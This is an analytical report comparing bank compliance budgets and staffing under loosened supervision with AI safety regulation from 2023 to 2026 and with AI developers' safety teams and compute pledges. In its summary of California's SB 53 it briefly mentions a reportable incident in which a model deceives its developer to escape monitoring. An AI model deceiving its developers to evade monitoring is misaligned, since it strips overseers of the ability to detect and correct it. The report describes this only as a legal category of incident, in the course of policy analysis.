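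Risk executives had also lowered their hiring plans. The accounting firm EY and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, surveyed chief risk officers or other senior risk executives at 101 banks in 31 countries between September and November 2025. EY's *Shifting priorities* reports that 49% expected to have more risk staff within three years, down from 68% a year earlier. The share expecting fewer rose from 16% to 30%. According to EY, this was the clearest slowdown in the survey's 15 years.

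Most of the expected changes were small. Of the respondents, 42% expected an increase of up to 15%, 24% expected a cut of up to 15%, and 22% expected no change. Based on the midpoint of each range, the average bank expected its risk staff to grow by a little under 2% over three years. On these figures, risk teams would almost stop growing.

North American compliance leaders were more optimistic about their budgets. *The 2026 ProSight Compliance Outlook Survey* (Devlin and Knox, 2026), published by an association that trains bankers, covered 150 people responsible for compliance at US and Canadian institutions in the first quarter of 2026. Half expected their compliance budget to grow by 5% or more a year over the next three years (about 16% or more in total), and only 6% expected it to shrink.

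More surprisingly, 76% of respondents thought the current administration's approach to bank regulation would increase their compliance budget, while 18% thought it would reduce it. Yet 93% agreed that they were likely to focus on material financial risks and move away from "box-checking" and pro-forma documentation. They seem to have planned to do less of that work and to increase spending on other compliance work by more than they saved.

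Smaller institutions were more pessimistic about their compliance budgets. Ncontracts, which sells compliance software, surveyed 183 US financial institutions in late 2025 and found that 64% of compliance teams expected their budget to stay the same or fall over the next 12 to 18 months. Only 19% of Devlin and Knox's respondents expected a flat or falling budget.

Some consultancies claim that much deeper cuts are already happening. Oliver Wyman's *5 steps to a next-generation bank chief compliance officer* (June 2026) claims that compliance chiefs face "rapidly shrinking budgets and headcounts", but gives no figures or examples. It recommends leaner departments with more senior staff, and Oliver Wyman earns money by advising banks on changes like these. *Why compliance still matters*, from the advisory firm Wipfli, is more tentative. It suggests that senior managers "may be pushing" for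 cuts and that compliance staff should resist them. Both firms may be right about their own clients, but neither provides evidence about banks in general.

### Why budgets might grow under looser federal rules

The compliance leaders' explanations involve state governments, future examiners and criminals.

States may add rules where federal agencies step back. Christopher Boersma, who manages ProSight's compliance products, told Devlin and Knox that banks operating in several states have to follow conflicting laws on AI, privacy, digital assets and consumer protection. A respondent from California expected the state to cancel out any federal relief. RSM's *Shifting federal priorities are reshaping regulation for financial institutions* (2026), another consultancy's article, lists algorithmic bias, data privacy and consumer protection in lending as state priorities. Such rules could create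 work for consumer compliance staff, but they give banks little reason to keep stress tests or risk committees.

Many bankers also expect federal rules to tighten again. In the ProSight survey, 55% said the changes to their compliance team's work were shorter-term and might well change under a new administration, while 45% called them durable. The CRO of a Midwestern community bank said the bank was still looking for better compliance systems because rules might tighten again after the next national elections. A compliance executive at a $500 million bank wanted to be able to "ramp up or down".

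The 55% is a share of respondents, not their estimate of the chance of tighter rules. But if a banker sees a 50% chance of tighter rules within three years, that works out to about 21% a year, well above the 13% at which the hypothetical bank in the decision rule would drop its full programme.

Later reviews of past conduct are a more immediate concern. In a "lookback", a bank reviews old transactions to find suspicious ones that it failed to report. A business leader at a global bank told Devlin and Knox that examiners often ask for lookbacks under anti-money-laundering law, so banks have to consider what they might be missing now. A chief risk officer in New England expected a future administration to judge the bank's present actions by different standards.

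The risk of a lookback, in which regulators order a bank to review past transactions, gives the bank a stronger reason to keep staff than the cost of rebuilding a team does. A bank that cuts its team can hire again when supervision tightens, but by then it will have accumulated missed transactions. This reason applies only where the legal duty still exists. Poor payment monitoring in 2026 may still lead to penalties in 2030, whereas a bank that lawfully stopped its stress tests after 2018 broke no rule that an examiner could later enforce.

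Analysts quoted in American Banker's *Banks face promise and peril with weakened regulators* make a similar argument. One doubted that banks would stop following rules just because a regulator was short of staff, unless the regulator indicated that it would not enforce certain things. In their August 2026 rule, the OCC and FDIC come close to indicating this for weaknesses that neither break the law nor threaten material financial harm. The analyst's argument still holds for legal duties.

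New fraud and cyber risks give banks a reason to spend regardless of what the government does. In the ProSight survey, 78% of respondents expected privacy, cybersecurity and information security to require more time and resources over the next three years. The figures were 74% for money-laundering rules, 61% for digital assets and 58% for payment systems, but 39% for examinations and fixing the problems that examiners find. The survey took place before April 7, 2026, when the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair met the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. A later survey might well have found more concern about cybersecurity.

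Because of this new spending, a bank's compliance budget can grow even if the bank has cut back on older safety practices. For example, a bank might spend $3 million more on detecting fraud and $1 million less on checking its risk models, and report a $2 million increase. Its customers would be better protected against fraud, but the bank might be more likely to misjudge the risk of its loans.

### Why the surveys disagree

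| | EY | Devlin and Knox | Ncontracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September to November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Late 2025 |
| Sample | 101 banks in 31 countries | 150 leaders in the US and Canada | 183 US institutions |
| Main respondents | Chief risk officers | Compliance executives | Compliance staff |
| Question | Number of risk staff within three years | Yearly change in compliance budget over three years | Compliance budget over 12 to 18 months |
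| Result | 49% more, 22% the same, 30% fewer | 81% up, 13% flat, 6% down | 64% flat or down |

EY asked about headcount and ProSight about budgets, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a bank might employ 100 people to review suspicious payments at an average cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million a year. If it buys software for $4 million a year and keeps only the 60 most experienced reviewers, who cost $110,000 each, the team shrinks by 40% but its budget rises by 6%, to $10.6 million. The bank's CRO could then truthfully report a smaller team while its compliance chief reports a larger budget.

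Some EY respondents expected such changes, with fewer junior staff doing routine work and more highly paid specialists, and 51% expected greater investment in risk data and analytics to meet supervisors' expectations. ProSight's budget figures also aren't adjusted for inflation. If salaries and software prices rise by 3% a year, a budget that grows by 5% pays for only about 2% more work.

At least 58% of respondents to the ProSight survey held compliance posts, and many would have been forecasting their own department's budget. They know its needs well but have an interest in expecting it to grow. CROs have a similar interest in larger risk teams, which makes their lower expectations more convincing. It would also be useful to survey finance directors, who might be planning cuts that neither group has heard about.

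Institution size probably explains much of the gap between the ProSight and Ncontracts survey results. More than half of ProSight's respondents worked at institutions with over $25 billion in assets, while 38% of institutions in the Ncontracts survey had only one or two compliance staff. An institution with two compliance officers can't easily trim the team by 10%, so its budget tends to stay flat until someone leaves or the workload clearly requires a third officer. Ncontracts also sells to institutions that want to do more with the same staff, so a finding of tight budgets suits its marketing.

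Its respondents also worried less about some of the risks that ProSight's respondents expected to spend more on. In total, 16% named cybersecurity as a leading compliance risk, down from a peak of 50% in 2021, and 25% named money laundering, down from 57%. Smaller banks did worry about fraud, however, since 79% of Bank Director's respondents called it a top risk.

All three surveys mainly record expectations, which bankers formed before the OCC and FDIC adopted their final rule on examiners' findings. Devlin and Knox come closest to measuring actual spending, by asking how budgets changed between 2025 and 2026. For electronic transactions, 54% reported an increase of 5% or more. For digital assets, 49% of institutions above $25 billion did so, but only 22% of smaller ones. Banks also face new risks or sell new products in these areas, so the increases are weak evidence about work that banks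 did mainly to satisfy examiners.

### Deregulation, automation and ordinary cost-cutting

Large US banks are cutting jobs, but the cuts began before the current loosening of regulation. The six biggest cut about 10,600 jobs in 2025, leaving 1.09 million, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). Wells Fargo cut more than 12,000, so the other five added staff on balance, even though Citigroup cut 3,000. Wells Fargo's chief executive told investors that headcount had fallen for 22 straight quarters (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), so its reductions began in 2020, well before regulators began cutting their own staff.

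The six banks cut over 5,000 more jobs in the first quarter of 2026, more than 4,000 of them at Wells Fargo, while earning $47.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5,000 Jobs in Most Profitable Quarter* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5,000 Jobs Even as They Notched Record Profits* (2026) links the cuts to banks' wish to do more with less, especially by using AI.

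Across the wider industry, job losses slowed as regulation loosened. US bank employment has fallen by about 81,000 since early 2023, according to KBRA's *Latest Payrolls Data Suggests Bank Job Cuts May Continue*. But in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, full-time employment at more than 4,400 banks fell by 4,076, a much smaller decline than in 2023 or 2024. Deregulation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the overall decline. However, these totals include all bank employees, so they might not show a shift from compliance to lending jobs.

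The EY survey allows a rough test of whether deregulation is reducing risk teams. Supervision has loosened most in the United States, and about 55% of North American CROs expected supervisors to pay even less attention to regulatory compliance risk, compared with 15% in Europe. If deregulation were the main reason for smaller teams, North American banks should have been much more likely to plan cuts.

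North American CROs were only slightly more likely than others to expect a cut of up to 15%. The share was 31%, which is consistent with 9 of 29 banks, compared with about 21% elsewhere. At the lower rate, six of the 29 banks would have expected such a cut, and a difference of three banks could easily be chance. EY does not give regional figures for larger cuts. The survey is therefore compatible with some effect of deregulation, but it does not show a large one.

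EY attributes the lower hiring plans primarily to AI in its executive summary, but calls AI one reason among others in a later chapter. Only 16% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount significantly, about half the share who expected smaller teams. Another 56% expected AI to make a stable workforce more productive, and 28% were still assessing its effect. One CRO thought that building the new systems would require more staff at first. AI, ordinary cost-cutting and looser supervision probably each explain part of the slowdown.

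The causes are also hard to separate because looser supervision can speed up automation. A bank that replaces reviewers with software risks criticism from examiners if the software misses something. When examiners visit less often and issue fewer binding findings, that risk falls, and the bank can replace the reviewers sooner. Managers might then attribute the lost jobs to AI, even though stricter supervision would have delayed the cuts. Where enforcement remains strict, as it does for money laundering, banks have more reason to keep experienced reviewers alongside the software.

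## Government pressure on AI developers from 2023 to 2026

Governments have tightened and relaxed safety rules for banks for decades, but AI developers faced little safety regulation before 2023, when the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT pushed governments to act. Since then, some governments have often increased pressure while others reduced it. For most of 2025, for example, the US federal government was withdrawing its demands while the European Union, California and New York were putting theirs into law.

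In the table, "binding" means that a developer could face a legal penalty for ignoring the measure.

| Date | Event | Direction | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading developers make safety commitments to the White House | Tighter | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report to the government | Tighter | Binding |
| May 2024 | Developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Tighter | Voluntary |
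| June 2024 | The EU enacts its AI Act | Tighter | Binding, from August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a strict safety bill, SB 1047 | Looser | Would have been binding |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | Ends a binding duty |
| July 2025 | Congress drops a ten-year ban on state AI laws | A loosening fails | – |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Looser | Recommendations to agencies |
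| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin | Tighter | Binding |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Tighter | Binding, from January 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Looser | Binds agencies only |
| December 19, 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Tighter | Binding, from January 2027 |
| March 2026 | New York cuts the RAISE Act's penalties | Looser | Still binding |
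| May 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of an order on testing | Looser | Would have been voluntary |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs a milder version | Tighter | Voluntary |
| June 12, 2026 | The government bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Tighter | Binding |
| July 2026 | Illinois requires yearly outside audits | Tighter | Binding, audits from January 2028 |
| August 2026 | Developers agree to an unpublished federal testing framework | Tighter | Voluntary |
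| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | Tighter, if passed | Proposal |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Probably tighter | – |

### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

The July 2023 White House commitments for AI companies covered testing models before release, protecting them from theft and telling the public about risks. Sixteen companies eventually signed the commitments and, by one later count, met about half of them, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

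Biden's Executive Order 14110 went further that October by requiring companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. No existing model had reached that threshold. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The newsletter concludes that the threshold never applied to any model, but this may be slightly overstated. Epoch AI, a research group, places xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above the threshold, and both came out in February 2025. Their developers must have been training them while the order was in force, and may have had to report on them confidentially.

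The Seoul commitments came in between, and 20 companies have signed them. They include a pledge to withhold any model whose risks are unacceptable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

Developers also had reason to expect a much stricter law in California. SB 1047 would have required them to hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. Most of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

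### The states and Europe tighten

Federal policy loosened further in 2025. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models with developers' consent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Action Plan, released in July, called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. But it also called for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks.

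Congress considered giving developers far more relief through a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill, but dropped the idea. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, proposed new disclosure duties for developers, and New York's legislature had just passed its RAISE Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the US threshold, but officials can designate smaller models too. Fines became possible in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale when the duties began into compliance.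 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties.

Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). By then, Republicans in Congress had resumed their efforts to block state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

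Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also set up a Justice Department team to sue states and threatened their share of $42 billion in broadband funding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

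An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and many legal scholars doubt that the federal government can override one without Congress. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also impose federal duties much like those in the state laws.

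Meanwhile, Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models and the first to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models in every state. If so, a developer that gained relief from the federal government still had to prepare for most of the same work in California.

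### What the laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same | The same, from January 2028 | Evaluate models and reduce their risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | The same | Yearly audit, from January 2028 | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
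| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

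However, the company writes the framework itself and may weaken it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore penalises a developer for breaking a promise but hardly for withdrawing one. In the invented example, withdrawing a promise cost the developer $20 million in lost trust, and having to publish a justification would add little to that.

Late amendments to SB 53 limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The newsletter is therefore mostly right that a developer has nothing to report until someone has died or a catastrophe has occurred. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, as long as this happens outside a test and markedly raises the risk of catastrophe.

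California's late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York similarly lowered its penalties in March 2026, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York legislature had also dropped a ban on releasing models that pose too great a risk.

Fines of this size are small compared with the cost of delaying a product. In the earlier example, three weeks of testing cost a developer $17 million, mostly in lost business. If its framework promised the tests, skipping them would save $17 million and risk a $1 million fine in California. Even if it were certain to be caught, the developer would gain $16 million, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. If the same developer had $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. A 6%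 chance of paying that fine would outweigh the savings, though regulators seldom impose the maximum.

New York comes closest to supervising AI developers as governments supervise banks. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. Large developers must register with the office every two years and pay its running costs. The office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). However, it will rely mainly on developers' incident reports and risk summaries for information, and the law does not provide for regular on-site examinations like those banks undergo.

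The Illinois audits may not fill that gap. An auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its own framework, so, according to the newsletter, a company could leave a known risk out of its framework and still pass.

### Washington turns to testing

Federal policy changed direction after April 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The White House drafted an order that would have let the government examine such models for up to 90 days before release, if their developers agreed.

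In May, Trump cancelled the signing of the order hours before the ceremony. According to the newsletter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had each spoken to him, and his adviser David Sacks had called the order unnecessary. OpenAI had supported the order. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

President Trump signed a milder order on June 2. It allows up to 30 days of government access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, though some industry officials had asked for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which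 models are capable enough to qualify for review. Under the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing. Even so, it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

Ten days later, the government issued a binding export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, CSIS reports. Developers deciding whether to join a voluntary review now knew that the government could restrict their products without one. This probably made the review harder to refuse, although this is not written in the order.

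On August 4, leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed to the testing framework drawn up under the June order. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, based on press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. During the review, the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be excluded.

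Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the framework "de facto licensing". The secrecy also makes companies' behaviour harder to judge, because outsiders may never find out if a developer gives the government 30 days with one model and five with the next.

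CAISI has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and any of the five could end its agreement.

### AI companies ask for rules, and voters change Congress

Some of the pressure in late 2026 came from inside the industry. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call.

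In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Under the law, the government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, since large banks sometimes favour rules that burden smaller competitors. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for a law that bound its rivals, so we cannot tell from its lobbying which motive is stronger. Sacks's objection also applies to the administration's own framework, since smaller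 developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

Members of Congress had begun to offer their own plans. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). According to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), lawmakers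 were by then more willing to regulate AI, but a law might still take a long time.

The November elections made a federal law more likely. Smith and two co-authors (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027 and that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. They expect the differing state laws to remain but think a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. Casar has already named a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the new Congress.

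Trump can veto any such law until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He might sign a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which has Republican sponsors and would replace the state rules he dislikes. The Sanders–Casar bill has little chance while he is president. But the new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents without his consent, so the change may affect companies well before any law passes.

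### AI developers had little to lose

The 2018 relief law freed many mid-sized banks from several safety requirements on a single day. The closest equivalent for AI developers came on January 20, 2025, when the government ended a requirement that they send it reports. No federal rule had required them to employ safety staff or withhold a dangerous model.

AI developers had no examiners to lose either. The AI Safety Institute began with a budget of $10 million and could test only what companies chose to share. The decision rule's term for expected penalties avoided was therefore already close to zero. If developers cut safety investment in early 2025, it must have been mainly for other reasons, such as competition or a belief that strict rules were no longer coming.

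AI developers also adopted these practices before laws required them, unlike many banks with stress testing. SB 53 includes a finding that the major AI developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claimed to do. CSIS describes governments and companies as developing these practices together, with the same few firms advising legislators in California, New York and Brussels. A developer that published a framework in 2024 may have valued it for its own sake, hoped to head off a stricter law, or both.

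The best period for seeing what developers do under light pressure therefore runs from January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, to that August, when the EU's duties took effect. Developers knew throughout that the EU's rules were coming, so they must have thought that anything they cut in those six months was unnecessary for compliance or easy to restore.

Published frameworks and model reports are weaker evidence of voluntary safety investment from January 2026 onward, because California's SB 53 requires them. The staff and computing power that developers devote to safety remain more informative, since none of the laws in the table sets a minimum for either. Congress could create a cleaner test by overriding the state laws without replacing them. Developers would then be released from most of their binding US safety duties on a single date, as mid-sized banks were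 released from stricter rules in 2018.

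## Safety teams and computing budgets at AI developers

AI developers disclose very little about the staff and computing power they devote to safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft publish no comparable yearly figures for safety staff or spending, and there is no equivalent of the government's estimates of bank employment. The evidence consists of a few outside estimates, job advertisements and, for OpenAI, a public record of safety teams being formed and disbanded.

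### Counting safety staff

In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she roughly estimated that 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. There is no comparable estimate for Meta or Microsoft.

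It is hard to say whether 3.4% is low. Compliance officers and financial examiners made up about 1.2% of staff at US deposit-taking institutions in 2016, but banks also employ many tellers, which lowers that share.

The estimates also differ widely. McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that OpenAI had 15 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind had 30. His figure for OpenAI is less than a tenth of Olson's, mainly because he counted only teams doing technical safety research full-time and relied partly on what the companies had published. OpenAI uses the word "safety" far more broadly. Its job advertisement *Data Scientist, Safety* covers posts in three departments and includes work such as detecting fraud, which McAleese's definition excludes.

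Headcounts can also mislead when a developer reassigns safety staff. Suppose a developer closes a safety team of 25 and moves everyone to product teams, where they spend half their time on safety. The developer could truthfully say that all 25 still work on safety, even though it no longer has a dedicated safety team and the hours spent on safety have halved.

Rapid growth also makes safety's share of staff or spending misleading. Anthropic grew from about 1,100 employees in 2025 to about 4,585 by February 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Niche That Became Mission-Critical in Eighteen Months* (2026), a weak source for such a precise figure. If its safety staff had doubled from 50 to 100 over that time, their share would have fallen from 4.5% to 2.2%. The effect is larger for computing. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third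 quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If safety's share had fallen from 20% to 1%, safety work would still receive more than four times as much money a year at the 2026 rate.

Job advertisements show which roles companies want to add. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They also counted 21 chip design openings at OpenAI, or 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall and about 50 in research. The analysis has no separate category for safety, so the number of safety posts among those 50 is unknown. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or none.

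Two other counts of job openings suggest that safety hiring differs between the companies. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, published in 2025 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found the most safety openings at Anthropic.

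### OpenAI's 20% computing pledge

OpenAI made the one specific public promise about a safety budget in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, and the company expected other teams to contribute.

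OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the promised 20% of its computing power, one person familiar with the work told Fortune. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provided 100 units a year. Over four years, the pledge would come to 80 units at 20% a year, or 20 units at 5% a year. If the company's total computing tripled every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's spending, it would use 4,000 units over the same period. The pledge would then be 2% of the total at the higher rate, or 0.5% at the lower one.

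Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set the team's regular budget every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Because the pledge covered four years, OpenAI could in theory have delivered most of it later, but it closed the team after ten months. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

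In a letter, senators asked OpenAI to say by August 13 whether it still planned to honour the pledge (US Senate, 2024). On August 1, chief executive Sam Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

Altman presented this as OpenAI's July 2023 promise, but read literally, it covers all of the company's computing, not just what it had secured by then. In the example, the amount would rise from at most 80 units to 800. However, "safety efforts" could include routine testing and abuse detection as well as research on superintelligence, which makes the new version much easier to meet. Outsiders can't check either version without a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its chips.

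### The teams OpenAI closed

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they wanted to focus more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

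Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes saw possible benefits but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can more easily change its training, but they may lose the independence that banks give their risk staff.

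Later that month, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman helped lead. Morris (2024) described it in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* as having the same job as the old team. A committee of directors could review safety decisions but could hardly do the research of 25 people.

Reassignment explains only part of what happened to the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks. Nearly half of them left over several months, up to August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Fortune for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

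OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single AI system about as capable as a person.

A third team, Mission Alignment, promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Altman announced Joshua Achiam as its leader on September 25, 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission. Data Phoenix reported that the company said the members were doing similar work in other roles and that such changes were routine. If that description is right, closing the team ended little research on dangerous models.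 Gizmodo reported that Achiam resigned in July 2026, a few days before the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left.

TNW reported that Heidecke left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under executive Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this on August 18. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

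The two sides largely agree on the arrangement but disagree about whether it still counts as a team. Senior staff in existing teams now handle each risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The former head of Preparedness moved to work on AI that improves itself. TNW notes that splitting the work puts the analysis of each risk next to the engineering, and that a central team's warnings can easily be ignored. The danger is that nobody below Jain considers the risks together. For example, a model might be only moderately good at hacking and at biology, but dangerous if it could break into a laboratory's computers and use what it found there.

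### The dismissals of October 2026

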